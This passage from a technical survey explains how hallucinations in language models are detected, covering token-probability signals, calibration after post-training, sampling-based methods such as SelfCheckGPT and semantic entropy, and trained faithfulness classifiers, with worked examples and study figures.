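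Grouping by meaning can't help with an open question such as "Name a town in France", because there are thousands of right answers with different meanings, and a model with perfect knowledge could give each a tiny probability. Kalai and colleagues' inequality is also useless here, because once acceptable answers outnumber wrong ones, |V|/|E| is above 1 and the limit on the classifier's error rate is above one half, which is no better than guessing. A possible remedy is to turn the answer into a closed question such as "Is Dijon a town in France?", which has one right answer. A detector can then use the probability of "True", as P(True) does.

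Rare names cause false alarms for a related reason. Suppose a biography correctly says that a painter "studied under Ewa Zawadzka". The first token of the name may be improbable because many names could follow "under", or because the sentence could have mentioned a school instead. The remaining tokens of the surname are then easy to predict, so a false alarm is most likely when the detector uses the minimum token probability.

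*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, and attributed this to the complexity of Arabic word forms. A threshold set on English answers would therefore raise more false alarms in Arabic. To correct for this, the paper rescaled the measurements for each language separately.

### Interchangeable words in long reasoning

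A model that writes out its reasoning may produce thousands of tokens for one problem, and many of the improbable ones have nothing to do with facts. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of nine open models on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Some of the frequent low-probability tokens were words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which were largely interchangeable with others and did not affect the logic. The others were words that expressed doubt, such as "messed", "confuse" and "misunderstood".

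Even with the interchangeable words included, the least probable tokens were the most useful for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Pathak and colleagues scored each solution by the average probability of its least probable tokens, and varied the share of tokens they included from 5% to 40%. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions differed most when they used the lowest 5–15%. The difference peaked at 10%, where the two groups' average scores were about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Including more tokens made the difference smaller because it added words that were easy to predict in any solution.

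That figure averages the size of the difference but ignores its direction. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-Math's incorrect solutions had higher average confidence than its correct ones, which the figure still counts as separation. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the confidence levels of correct and incorrect solutions almost coincided.

Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. If confidence tracked correctness, a model's most confident tenth of solutions would be more accurate than its most confident half. This was true of six of the nine models. For the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 70% in the top tenth and 62% in the top half. The other three models showed the reverse, with Gemma-7B's accuracy at 15% in the top tenth and 25% in the top half. Misplaced confidence came partly from repetition.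 Phi-4-Reasoning sometimes kept repeating itself after reaching an answer, and repeated text is so predictable that it raises the average confidence. A developer who wants to use this signal should first check whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower accuracy in the chosen model.

### When earlier text has already settled the answer

A reasoning model can give its final answer a probability close to 1 only because its reasoning has already settled on that answer. If the model was equally likely to reason its way to 1912 or to 1921, each year has a probability of about 0.5 across all the reasoning it might have written. A detector that uses only the final answer's probability, given the reasoning that was written, misses the error if the year is wrong.

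To detect uncertainty that arose during the reasoning, we can examine the probabilities of the reasoning tokens or have the model reason again from the start, but neither method is fully reliable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that models were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. Base models were underconfident, while post-trained models were underconfident on one dataset and overconfident on the other.

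The decisive token is also hard to find in ordinary sentences. Yeom and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B Instruct answer 500 questions in full sentences and located the token where each answer was decided. That token had the highest entropy in only 20% of cases. The probability of the generated token detected errors with an AUROC of just 0.55 to 0.62, and it did no better at the decisive token than at the surrounding tokens.

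### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors can't result from missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using the most likely tokens and five using sampling. They then placed each question in a longer prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. The other is a story about two students, in which Alice is smarter but Bob has to answer the questions.

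They kept the cases in which the model now gave a wrong answer and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from an equal number of correct ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain, although the model still tended to be more certain when it was correct. Semantic entropy also missed some of these errors, so competing wordings do not explain the result.

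The 10–40% range applies to a selected group of errors and is not an estimate of how many of all hallucinations are confident. The story about Bob also complicates the result, since a wrong answer may get a high probability because it is a likely continuation of a story about the weaker student. The probability would then still describe the text well, but the text would not be an attempt at a correct answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the child contains no such hint and produced similar results.

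Confident errors alone don't prove poor calibration, because a model that is usually confident will make many of its mistakes confidently. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 900 answers with a probability of 0.95 and 100 with a probability of 0.4. It will get 45 of the first group and 60 of the second wrong, so 43% of its errors will be answers with a probability of 0.95.

These errors recur across prompts, which is better evidence that they are more than the errors that would normally remain. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced confident errors under the two prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B on the TriviaQA question set, with certainty measured by the first token, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt did so under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%.

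### What the 16–47% figure means

Yeom and colleagues gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters. At the first token of the answer, they added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, this total was at least 0.2. They call these cases commitment failures. The share rose with model size in both families and was highest for Llama-3.1-70B.

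The threshold of 0.2 applies to the correct answer, not to the model's confidence in the wrong one. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a token that fitted the correct answer and then went wrong. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" when the correct answer is Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to answering Adam Smith, since many other names begin the same way.

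In the remaining 20% or so, the first token was wrong. These cases make up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers, depending on the model, and are better evidence that the correct answer was a serious alternative. The errors can't be extremely confident, because the correct answer has a probability of at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the wrong token. On average, the wrong token's probability ranged from 0.31 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 for the largest. A detector that flagged first tokens with a probability below 0.6 would catch many of these errors.

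The errors that look nearly certain began correctly. When the first two tokens of a wrong answer matched an accepted answer, the entropy at the second token averaged only 0.10 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-72B. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". But their marking rule, taken literally, would accept that response because it contains the correct name. A correct answer in a wording missing from the list of accepted answers would also have a matching start and very low entropy, so some of these apparent errors may be marking mistakes.

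The study shows that a model can give the wrong answer while the right one still has substantial probability, but it doesn't establish that up to 47% of hallucinations are confident, or that the models "knew" the right answer in all these cases.

When Yeom and colleagues chose the most likely meaning instead of the most likely token, they corrected only about 6% of the answers that went wrong at the first token in the two largest base models. In the post-trained versions, they corrected about 2%, because nearly all the correct answer's probability was already on a single token and the wrong token had a higher probability.

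### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training can worsen calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less closely. This can't be because probability was split among different wordings of the same answer, since every answer is a single letter.

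Newer measurements also show that post-trained models tend to give their wrong answers higher probabilities than base models do. In Yeom and colleagues' data, the average probability of a wrong first token was about 0.3 in base models of nearly every size. In post-trained models it rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. Simhi and colleagues found that, under the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depend more on how the question is phrased than the base version's do.

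Reinforcement learning is not the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can draw answers at random with specified probabilities. It measures the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities. A model that should answer "heads" half the time and does so 74% of the time has an error of 0.24. For OLMo-2, a family of open models with versions available from each stage of training, the average error was:

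| Stage of training | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example conversations | 0.321 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The error also grew in a Mistral model that was trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to its public description. These tests measure random choice, not factual accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. But the tasks are similar, because a calibrated model with equal evidence for two dates would have to give each about half the probability.

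The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that post-trained models often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", which makes first-token probabilities a poor guide to accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. A developer who uses P(True) could therefore try presenting the answer as the user's.

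### Why rewarding guesses produces confident errors

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how benchmarks score answers. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. Training models to do well on such benchmarks teaches them to guess.

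This explains why a model answers at all, but not why its answer would have a high token probability. Kalai and colleagues use "overconfident" to describe a specific answer, such as "September 30", where "Sometime in autumn" would be more honest. Such a guess may still have a low probability, in which case a detector can catch it.

High probabilities can follow when training maximises the score itself. Suppose the evidence gives one date a 40% chance of being right and another 35%. A model that answers with the first date with probability q, and otherwise with the second, has an expected score of

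0.40q + 0.35(1 − q),

which is highest when q = 1. Training for this score therefore pushes the model towards giving the first date every time with a probability near 1, even though that date is wrong 60% of the time. Real training doesn't go all the way, but the pressure is in that direction. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) confirms that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards harms calibration.

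Different scoring can reduce the pressure to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so it is better to abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5 points, so it is better to answer.

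*Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model state its confidence and adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and one given with 30% loses 0.09. This improved accuracy and the calibration of the stated confidence, but a developer can't assume that the token probabilities improve too. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains the output probabilities themselves. The training made 12 models much better at matching specified random distributions, including kinds they had not seen in training, but it may not make factual answers better calibrated. Post-training therefore probably doesn't have to damage calibration, but a developer who uses someone else's model can't control whether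 it does.

Detectors can still use a model's probabilities to rank answers after the model loses calibration. If post-training inflates the probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order, the developer only has to raise the threshold. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score averaged 0.82 on three post-trained models, so much of the ranking is preserved on short questions.

Post-training also reduces the number of errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which developers accept worse calibration for fewer hallucinations. Users may well be better off with such a model, even if its remaining errors are harder to detect from its probabilities.

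### Probability does not separate truth from faithfulness

All three premises concern truth, so even if they held, they would not cover faithfulness errors. A token's probability depends on both the supplied document and the training data, and the two influences can't be separated from a single number. If a model is given the invented document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, "Mars" may have a high probability because it is in the document, and "Paris" may have one because of the training data. A high probability therefore can't be used to tell whether the answer is true or faithful to the document.

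### The weaker claim that survives

The evidence supports only the claim that, among answers from the same model, in the same language and to the same kind of question, low-probability answers are more likely to be wrong than high-probability ones. A low probability is therefore a reason to check an answer, though answers with a high probability can also be false.

The assumption that low probability means hallucination holds best for short factual questions that have one right answer and few ways to phrase it, when the model answers directly and without a document. It also holds for single claims in a longer text if the detector corrects for wording, but the signal is weaker. CCP's AUROC on English biographies, for example, was 0.58 to 0.71. For written reasoning, the assumption holds for some models, but the relationship is reversed for others. Probability is a poor basis for judging answers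 to open-ended questions, final answers that follow long reasoning, popular misconceptions, facts that have changed since training, or faithfulness to a document.

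## Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree

Detectors in this family ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, because a model that is guessing will often change its answer, while one that has learned the fact well should repeat it. They need no documents or labelled examples, and most versions need only the text of the answers.

The developer chooses the number of samples and the temperature, generates the samples, compares them, and turns their disagreement into a score. Each sample has to start from the same prompt in a fresh conversation, because the model may repeat an earlier answer if it is in the context.

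### Choosing the number of samples and the temperature

Most systems generate the answer shown to the user at a temperature near zero, then draw comparison samples at a higher one. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, used a temperature of 0.05 for the answer and 0.8 for nine samples. Gabriel and Wang drew ten samples at 0.7, and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, drew 25 at 1.0.

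Taking more samples makes it less likely that they will all repeat an error the model makes only some of the time. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.8. Five samples will all contain that answer in 33% of cases, ten samples in 11% and twenty in 1%. But extra samples do little to expose the errors a model makes with the most confidence. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, twenty samples will still all contain it in 82% of cases.

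Temperature has a similar effect. In the earlier example of three candidate tokens, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of the most likely one from 0.6 to 0.78. If each token is a whole answer, the chance that all ten samples give the most likely answer rises from 0.6% to about 9%. But if the temperature is too high, the model gives other answers even to questions it can answer correctly. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar got their best results at 0.5, but later work has mostly used higher settings. The best value probably depends on the model, so testing a few is worthwhile.

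A developer can generate the samples in parallel to limit the delay, but still pays for each one and for comparing them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of an entailment model. This cost is one reason researchers have trained classifiers to predict the result of these comparisons from the language model's hidden states for a single answer.

### SelfCheckGPT

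Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. It takes a long answer one sentence at a time and scores how poorly the other samples support each sentence. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- BERTScore finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using vectors that represent the meaning of words in context.
- The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the original answer and the samples lead to the same choices.
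- The n-gram version builds a simple word-frequency model from the samples and flags sentences whose words are rare in them.
- The entailment version asks an entailment model whether each sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompting version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1.

For the entailment version, let z_e and z_c be the entailment model's raw scores for "supports" and "contradicts" when it compares sample n with the sentence. The contradiction score for that sample is

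P_n = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and the sentence's score is the average of P_1 to P_N over the N samples.

The formula leaves out the probability of "neutral", which can distort the result. Suppose a sample never mentions the fact, and the entailment model gives "supports" a probability of 0.02, "neutral" 0.94 and "contradicts" 0.04. The contradiction score is then 0.04/0.06, or 0.67, although the sample contains almost no evidence either way.

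In the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 biographies in the style of Wikipedia, and human annotators labelled their 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.73. With 20 samples, the entailment version reached 0.925 and the prompting version 0.934, compared with 0.875 for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

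Later results vary much more. Li, Dai and Li report an AUROC of 0.685 for the prompting version on TriviaQA for one of their models, but only 0.548 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The answers in these tests were short, whereas Manakul and colleagues designed the method for passages with many sentences.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed it further in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

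The method groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if, according to an entailment model, each supports the other. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" supports "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but the shorter sentence doesn't support the year, so the two go into separate groups.

The software usually takes the answers in turn and compares each with one representative of every existing group. It adds the answer to a group if the support runs both ways, and starts a new group if none matches. The semantic entropy is then

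SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where the sum runs over the groups C and P(C) is the share of each group.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 nats using natural logarithms. The maximum for ten samples is 2.30 nats, when every answer has a different meaning, and the minimum is 0, when all ten are identical, even if they are all wrong. Li, Dai and Li use logarithms to base 2, which turn 0.90 into 1.30, so a threshold from one paper may need converting before it is applied to another paper's scores.

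There are two ways to calculate the shares. The counting version, also called discrete semantic entropy, divides the number of samples in each group by the total, as in the example. The probability-weighted version adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the sum for all groups. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the weighted version when token probabilities are available and the counting version otherwise.

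Suppose the samples are "Kigali", with a sequence probability of 0.5, "The capital is Kigali", with 0.1, and "Butare", with 0.2. Counting the samples gives Kigali a share of 2/3, for an entropy of 0.64. Weighting them by probability gives it 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, for an entropy of 0.56. Weighting gets more information from a few samples, but it relies on sequence probabilities, so the developer may need to correct for length.

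Semantic entropy describes the whole set of samples rather than the answer the user sees. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.90 whether the displayed answer belongs to the largest group or the smallest. Gabriel and Wang used the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, which in this example would be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the answer's group.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and found that it predicted errors better than entropy over wordings. The 2024 paper tested six models on five question sets. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True).

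Li, Dai and Li found lower figures for three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The counting version scored 0.73 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, 0.69 to 0.71 on SQuAD and 0.66 to 0.72 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. Semantic entropy is still a useful signal for a method that requires no training.

### Splitting long answers and checking key facts

Grouping whole answers doesn't work for long text. Two biographies of the same person rarely support each other in every detail, so each would form its own group and the entropy would be high even if they agreed on every fact they both mentioned.

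Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sample several answers to each question and measure the entropy for each claim. This can take a lot of computation. A biography with 20 claims, two questions per claim and five answers per question would need 200 extra generations.

ConFactCheck, from *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), uses less compute because it asks about each fact only once. It finds the names, dates and other key facts in each sentence, and a small model writes a question for each. The language model answers these questions at a low temperature, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the new answers match the original facts.

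In one example, the original sentence gives the years of Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. The country and the competition match but the years don't, so one of the three key facts fails and the sentence scores 0.33. The developer can also see which fact to check.

ConFactCheck runs another check on facts that match, using the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer. If those probabilities are nearly equal, it treats the fact as a hallucination. The full method therefore needs token probabilities as well as text.

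Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WikiBio is the set of GPT-3 biographies from the original SelfCheckGPT test, and the others are question sets. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Dataset | Model | SelfCheckGPT, prompting | ConFactCheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-Open | Llama | 0.76 | 0.73 |
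| NQ-Open | Qwen | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | Llama | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| WebQA | Qwen | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio | Llama | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| WikiBio | Qwen | 0.90 | 0.85 |

SelfCheckGPT did better in four rows and ConFactCheck in three, and both average 0.785. The reason to prefer ConFactCheck is therefore efficiency, since Gupta and colleagues report that it is significantly faster and makes fewer calls to the model. On long text, where splitting matters most, SelfCheckGPT was clearly more accurate.

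### Repeated errors, legitimate variety and grouping mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors, where an irrelevant detail such as the random seed used in sampling can change the answer. They exclude errors learned from false training text, false statements that a model makes because training rewarded them, and systematic failures of reasoning. They therefore don't claim that semantic entropy is a general hallucination detector.

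A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. When Li, Dai and Li drew ten answers to each SQuAD question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all ten were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations. The share with zero semantic entropy is probably higher, because ten answers can make the same mistake in different words. Hallucinations with zero semantic entropy get the same score as the model's most consistent correct answers, so no threshold can separate them.

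Open questions can cause false alarms because their correct answers can vary. If a model is asked several times to name a French town and gives ten different ones, the entropy is 2.30, the same as for ten different invented birthdays. It is therefore safer to use the detector only on questions that should have one answer.

Grouping mistakes can make the entropy too high or too low. If ten answers mean the same thing but the entailment model splits them into two groups of five, the entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. If the model merges two conflicting answers, the entropy is too low. Differences in detail can also raise the entropy, even when the entailment model makes no mistake. "1867" and "7 November 1867" are both correct dates of birth for Marie Curie, but only the longer one entails the other. The order of the answers can also affect the result, because each new answer is compared with only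 one member of a group.

Some methods measure how similar two answers are instead of making a yes-or-no decision about whether they belong together. Vipulanandan and colleagues describe Kernel Language Entropy, which uses these degrees of similarity, and Semantic Nearest Neighbour Entropy, which combines the similarities between pairs of answers without forming groups. They note that such methods still depend on how well the similarity measure works.

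### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others, an effect known as snowballing. A model that names the wrong university in a biography may go on to invent a degree and a supervisor there. Chakrabarti studied snowballing by having Claude extract the claims from long answers and check them by searching the web.

The study looked at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The larger model made fewer errors, but an error was a stronger sign that another would follow. Some of this pattern may arise because the model knows less about certain parts of a topic, rather than because one error causes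 the next.

Chakrabarti also tested for a causal effect by using a stronger model to adjust the next-token probabilities at points where the two models disagreed. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The result supports a causal explanation, but the figures come from each model's best setting, chosen after the experiment.

The paper argues that detectors based only on a model's own samples can't see part of the problem. For each candidate token, it compares the probability from the model, p_M, with the probability from a stronger model, p_O:

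δ = log p_M − log p_O.

The average of δ², weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the square of the average δ plus the variance of δ. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the stronger model also gives them 0.5 each, the risk is 0. If the stronger model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the risk is 0.48. The first model's entropy is 0.69 in both cases, so you can't calculate the risk from its probabilities alone.

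To test this on semantic entropy, Chakrabarti used 25 samples per prompt. For each unsupported claim, an entailment model decided whether each sample supported it, contradicted it or was neutral, and the score was the entropy over these three groups. The table compares the first error in a run of errors with the errors that came directly after it:

| Model | Entropy, first errors | Entropy, later errors | Number of first errors | Number of later errors |
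| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Later errors scored 28% to 34% lower than first errors, but there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector with one threshold for all claims would therefore tend to catch the first error and miss more of the later ones.

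The scoring rule may explain part of this drop. Suppose a biography invents a supervisor whom none of the 25 samples mentions. All 25 samples are neutral, so the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all 25 confirmed the claim. Details that follow from an invented fact are especially unlikely to appear in samples without that fact. The share of samples that support the claim would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 0 when all the samples are neutral and 1 when they all confirm the claim.

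The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. If entropy falls just as much for supported claims that appear later in an answer, a detector could correct for position and still rank the claims well. The test therefore shows a weakness in this version of semantic entropy, but it doesn't show how many errors a well-tuned detector would miss.

The evidence on SelfCheckGPT is weaker still. Chakrabarti implemented its prompting version on the same samples but reports no scores for it and leaves a direct comparison to later work. Chakrabarti predicts that SelfCheckGPT will miss the same errors because it too relies on the model's own samples. But the prompting version counts a sample that doesn't support a claim as evidence against the claim, so it should give the invented supervisor a score near 1. It may therefore do better on these errors than the entropy test suggests.

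### Fine-tuning a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li fine-tune the model to express correct answers in more varied ways. They hope it will then also vary the facts when it is unsure of them, which would make repeated errors easier to detect.

The first technique trains the model on several correct answers to each question, worded differently but with the same meaning. A language model writes the variants and checks that they agree with the original. The second technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of outputs. The preferred output is a list of varied answers with the same meaning, and the rejected one is a list of near-identical answers.

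They tested both techniques on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. Averaging their results over the nine combinations gives these AUROC figures for semantic entropy:

| Training | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.712 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.736 |
| Fine-tuning on varied answers | 0.749 |
| DPO for variety | 0.746 |
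| Both techniques for variety | 0.761 |

Standard fine-tuning accounts for about half of the improvement, so variety adds only about 0.025. The combined technique beat standard fine-tuning in all nine cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Each technique was less reliable on its own. For example, DPO scored 0.698 for Mistral on SQuAD, below the original model's 0.708.

Li, Dai and Li found that, as they intended, variety in wording increased for all answers, while disagreement in meaning increased mainly for hallucinated ones. However, fine-tuning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the AUROC figures for different versions are based on different sets of errors. Only developers who can train the model can use the technique, and they would have to check that it doesn't make the answers less accurate.

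### Asking other models

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake, so ConFactCheck lets the developer use a different model to answer the questions about key facts. In the WikiBio test, which used biographies written by GPT-3, ConFactCheck scored 0.86 with Llama as the checker and 0.85 with Qwen. This suggests that even a fairly small model can find another model's errors.

Researchers at MIT also look beyond whether one model's answers agree with each other. They take a standard measure of the model's uncertainty and add an estimate of how far the model is from an ideal one, according to MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*. On ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics, the sum identified unreliable answers better than either measure alone. The added measure can flag confident errors that the standard one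 misses.

Two models can still agree on a wrong answer, since models trained on much of the same web text may share a popular misconception. A weaker model may also contradict a correct answer because it has not learned the fact. A second model is most useful when it has learned the relevant facts and was trained differently from the first.

### Estimating the answers not yet sampled

A few samples can also understate how uncertain a model is. If a model chose evenly among 365 birthdays, its true entropy would be 5.90. An estimate from three samples cannot exceed 1.10, because they contain at most three different dates.

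The Good–Turing estimate can correct for this by using f₁, the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. After n samples, the probability that the next one will give a new answer is roughly f₁/n. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, that probability is 1/10. If three samples give three different birthdays, it is 3/3, which suggests that further sampling would produce many more dates.

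*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines this kind of estimate with a graph of how similar the sampled answers are, then uses the result to estimate the total number of meanings and correct the entropy. The method improved detection of wrong answers most when the fewest answers were sampled, so it may be most useful where each sample takes a lot of compute.

Vipulanandan and colleagues, at the University of Miami, correct the probabilities of the sampled answers instead. They use mathematics from quantum physics to estimate how much each answer's sequence probability would change under a small disturbance. They then move unstable probabilities towards 0.5, lowering a 0.9 and raising a 0.1, and leave stable ones almost unchanged.

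The Miami method then groups the answers by meaning and calculates a different form of entropy, −log Σ P(C)². For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 0.78 instead of 0.90. The researchers report that the method consistently improved AUROC over earlier methods in 116 experiments on eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to *Scientists Have Developed a Method That Can Teach AI to Say "I Don't Know"*, on the news site Finance.ua, the team also estimates the probability of answers that the model could have given but didn't.

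None of these corrections to the entropy helps when every sample contains the same error. If all ten answers are identical, none has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of unseen answers is zero. Adjusting the answers' probabilities doesn't help either, because there is still only one group, with a share of 1, so the entropy is still 0.

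## Training a classifier to judge the text

When a model makes the same mistake in every sample, a sampling method has no disagreement to measure. A trained classifier can still catch the mistake because it judges the text itself, usually by comparing it with a source, such as a document the user supplied or passages a search returned. Developers build many of these classifiers for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software finds relevant passages and the language model answers from them.

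Building a classifier takes four steps:

1. Collect answers with their sources, and label what each source supports.
2. Choose the unit that gets a score: the whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a token.
3. Train a model to give the correct label a high probability. The usual penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.
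4. Use the trained model's probability of "supported" as the score, and flag anything below a threshold, commonly 0.5.

A developer can also prompt a large language model to judge the text. This avoids training a classifier, but the developer still needs labelled examples to test the model's judgments.

### A small example

Suppose the source is "The Harbour Museum opened in 1923. It is closed on Mondays." The answer is "The museum opened in 1923. Admission is free." The source supports the first sentence of the answer, while the second adds a detail. A classifier that compares single sentences sees four pairs, and might score them like this:

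| Source sentence | Answer sentence | Probability of "supported" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Harbour Museum opened in 1923. | The museum opened in 1923. | 0.97 |
| It is closed on Mondays. | The museum opened in 1923. | 0.01 |
| The Harbour Museum opened in 1923. | Admission is free. | 0.02 |
| It is closed on Mondays. | Admission is free. | 0.03 |

The answer sentence about the opening date has a best score of 0.97, and the one about the admission price has a best score of 0.03, so the detector flags the price. Admission may be free, but that claim isn't in the source, so it is a faithfulness error. For the whole answer, the mean of the two scores is 0.50, which is the usual threshold, while the minimum is 0.03.

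A classifier that can take the whole source at once is given only two pairs, each made up of the source and one answer sentence. A token classifier takes the source and the full answer together, and should mark the words "Admission is free" as unsupported.

### Entailment models and long documents

Entailment models already classify whether one text supports another, so they are a natural choice for this task. However, most of their training examples are pairs of single sentences, and the models often fail on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an entailment model assigned a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a three-sentence summary, although no sentence in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

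To solve this, they compared every document sentence with every summary sentence, kept the highest score for each summary sentence, and averaged those scores. In the same example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the mean was 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the mean would be 0.985.

Averaging the sentence scores can hide a single error in a long answer, just as averaging token probabilities can, so a developer who wants to catch such errors should keep the individual scores or use the lowest one.

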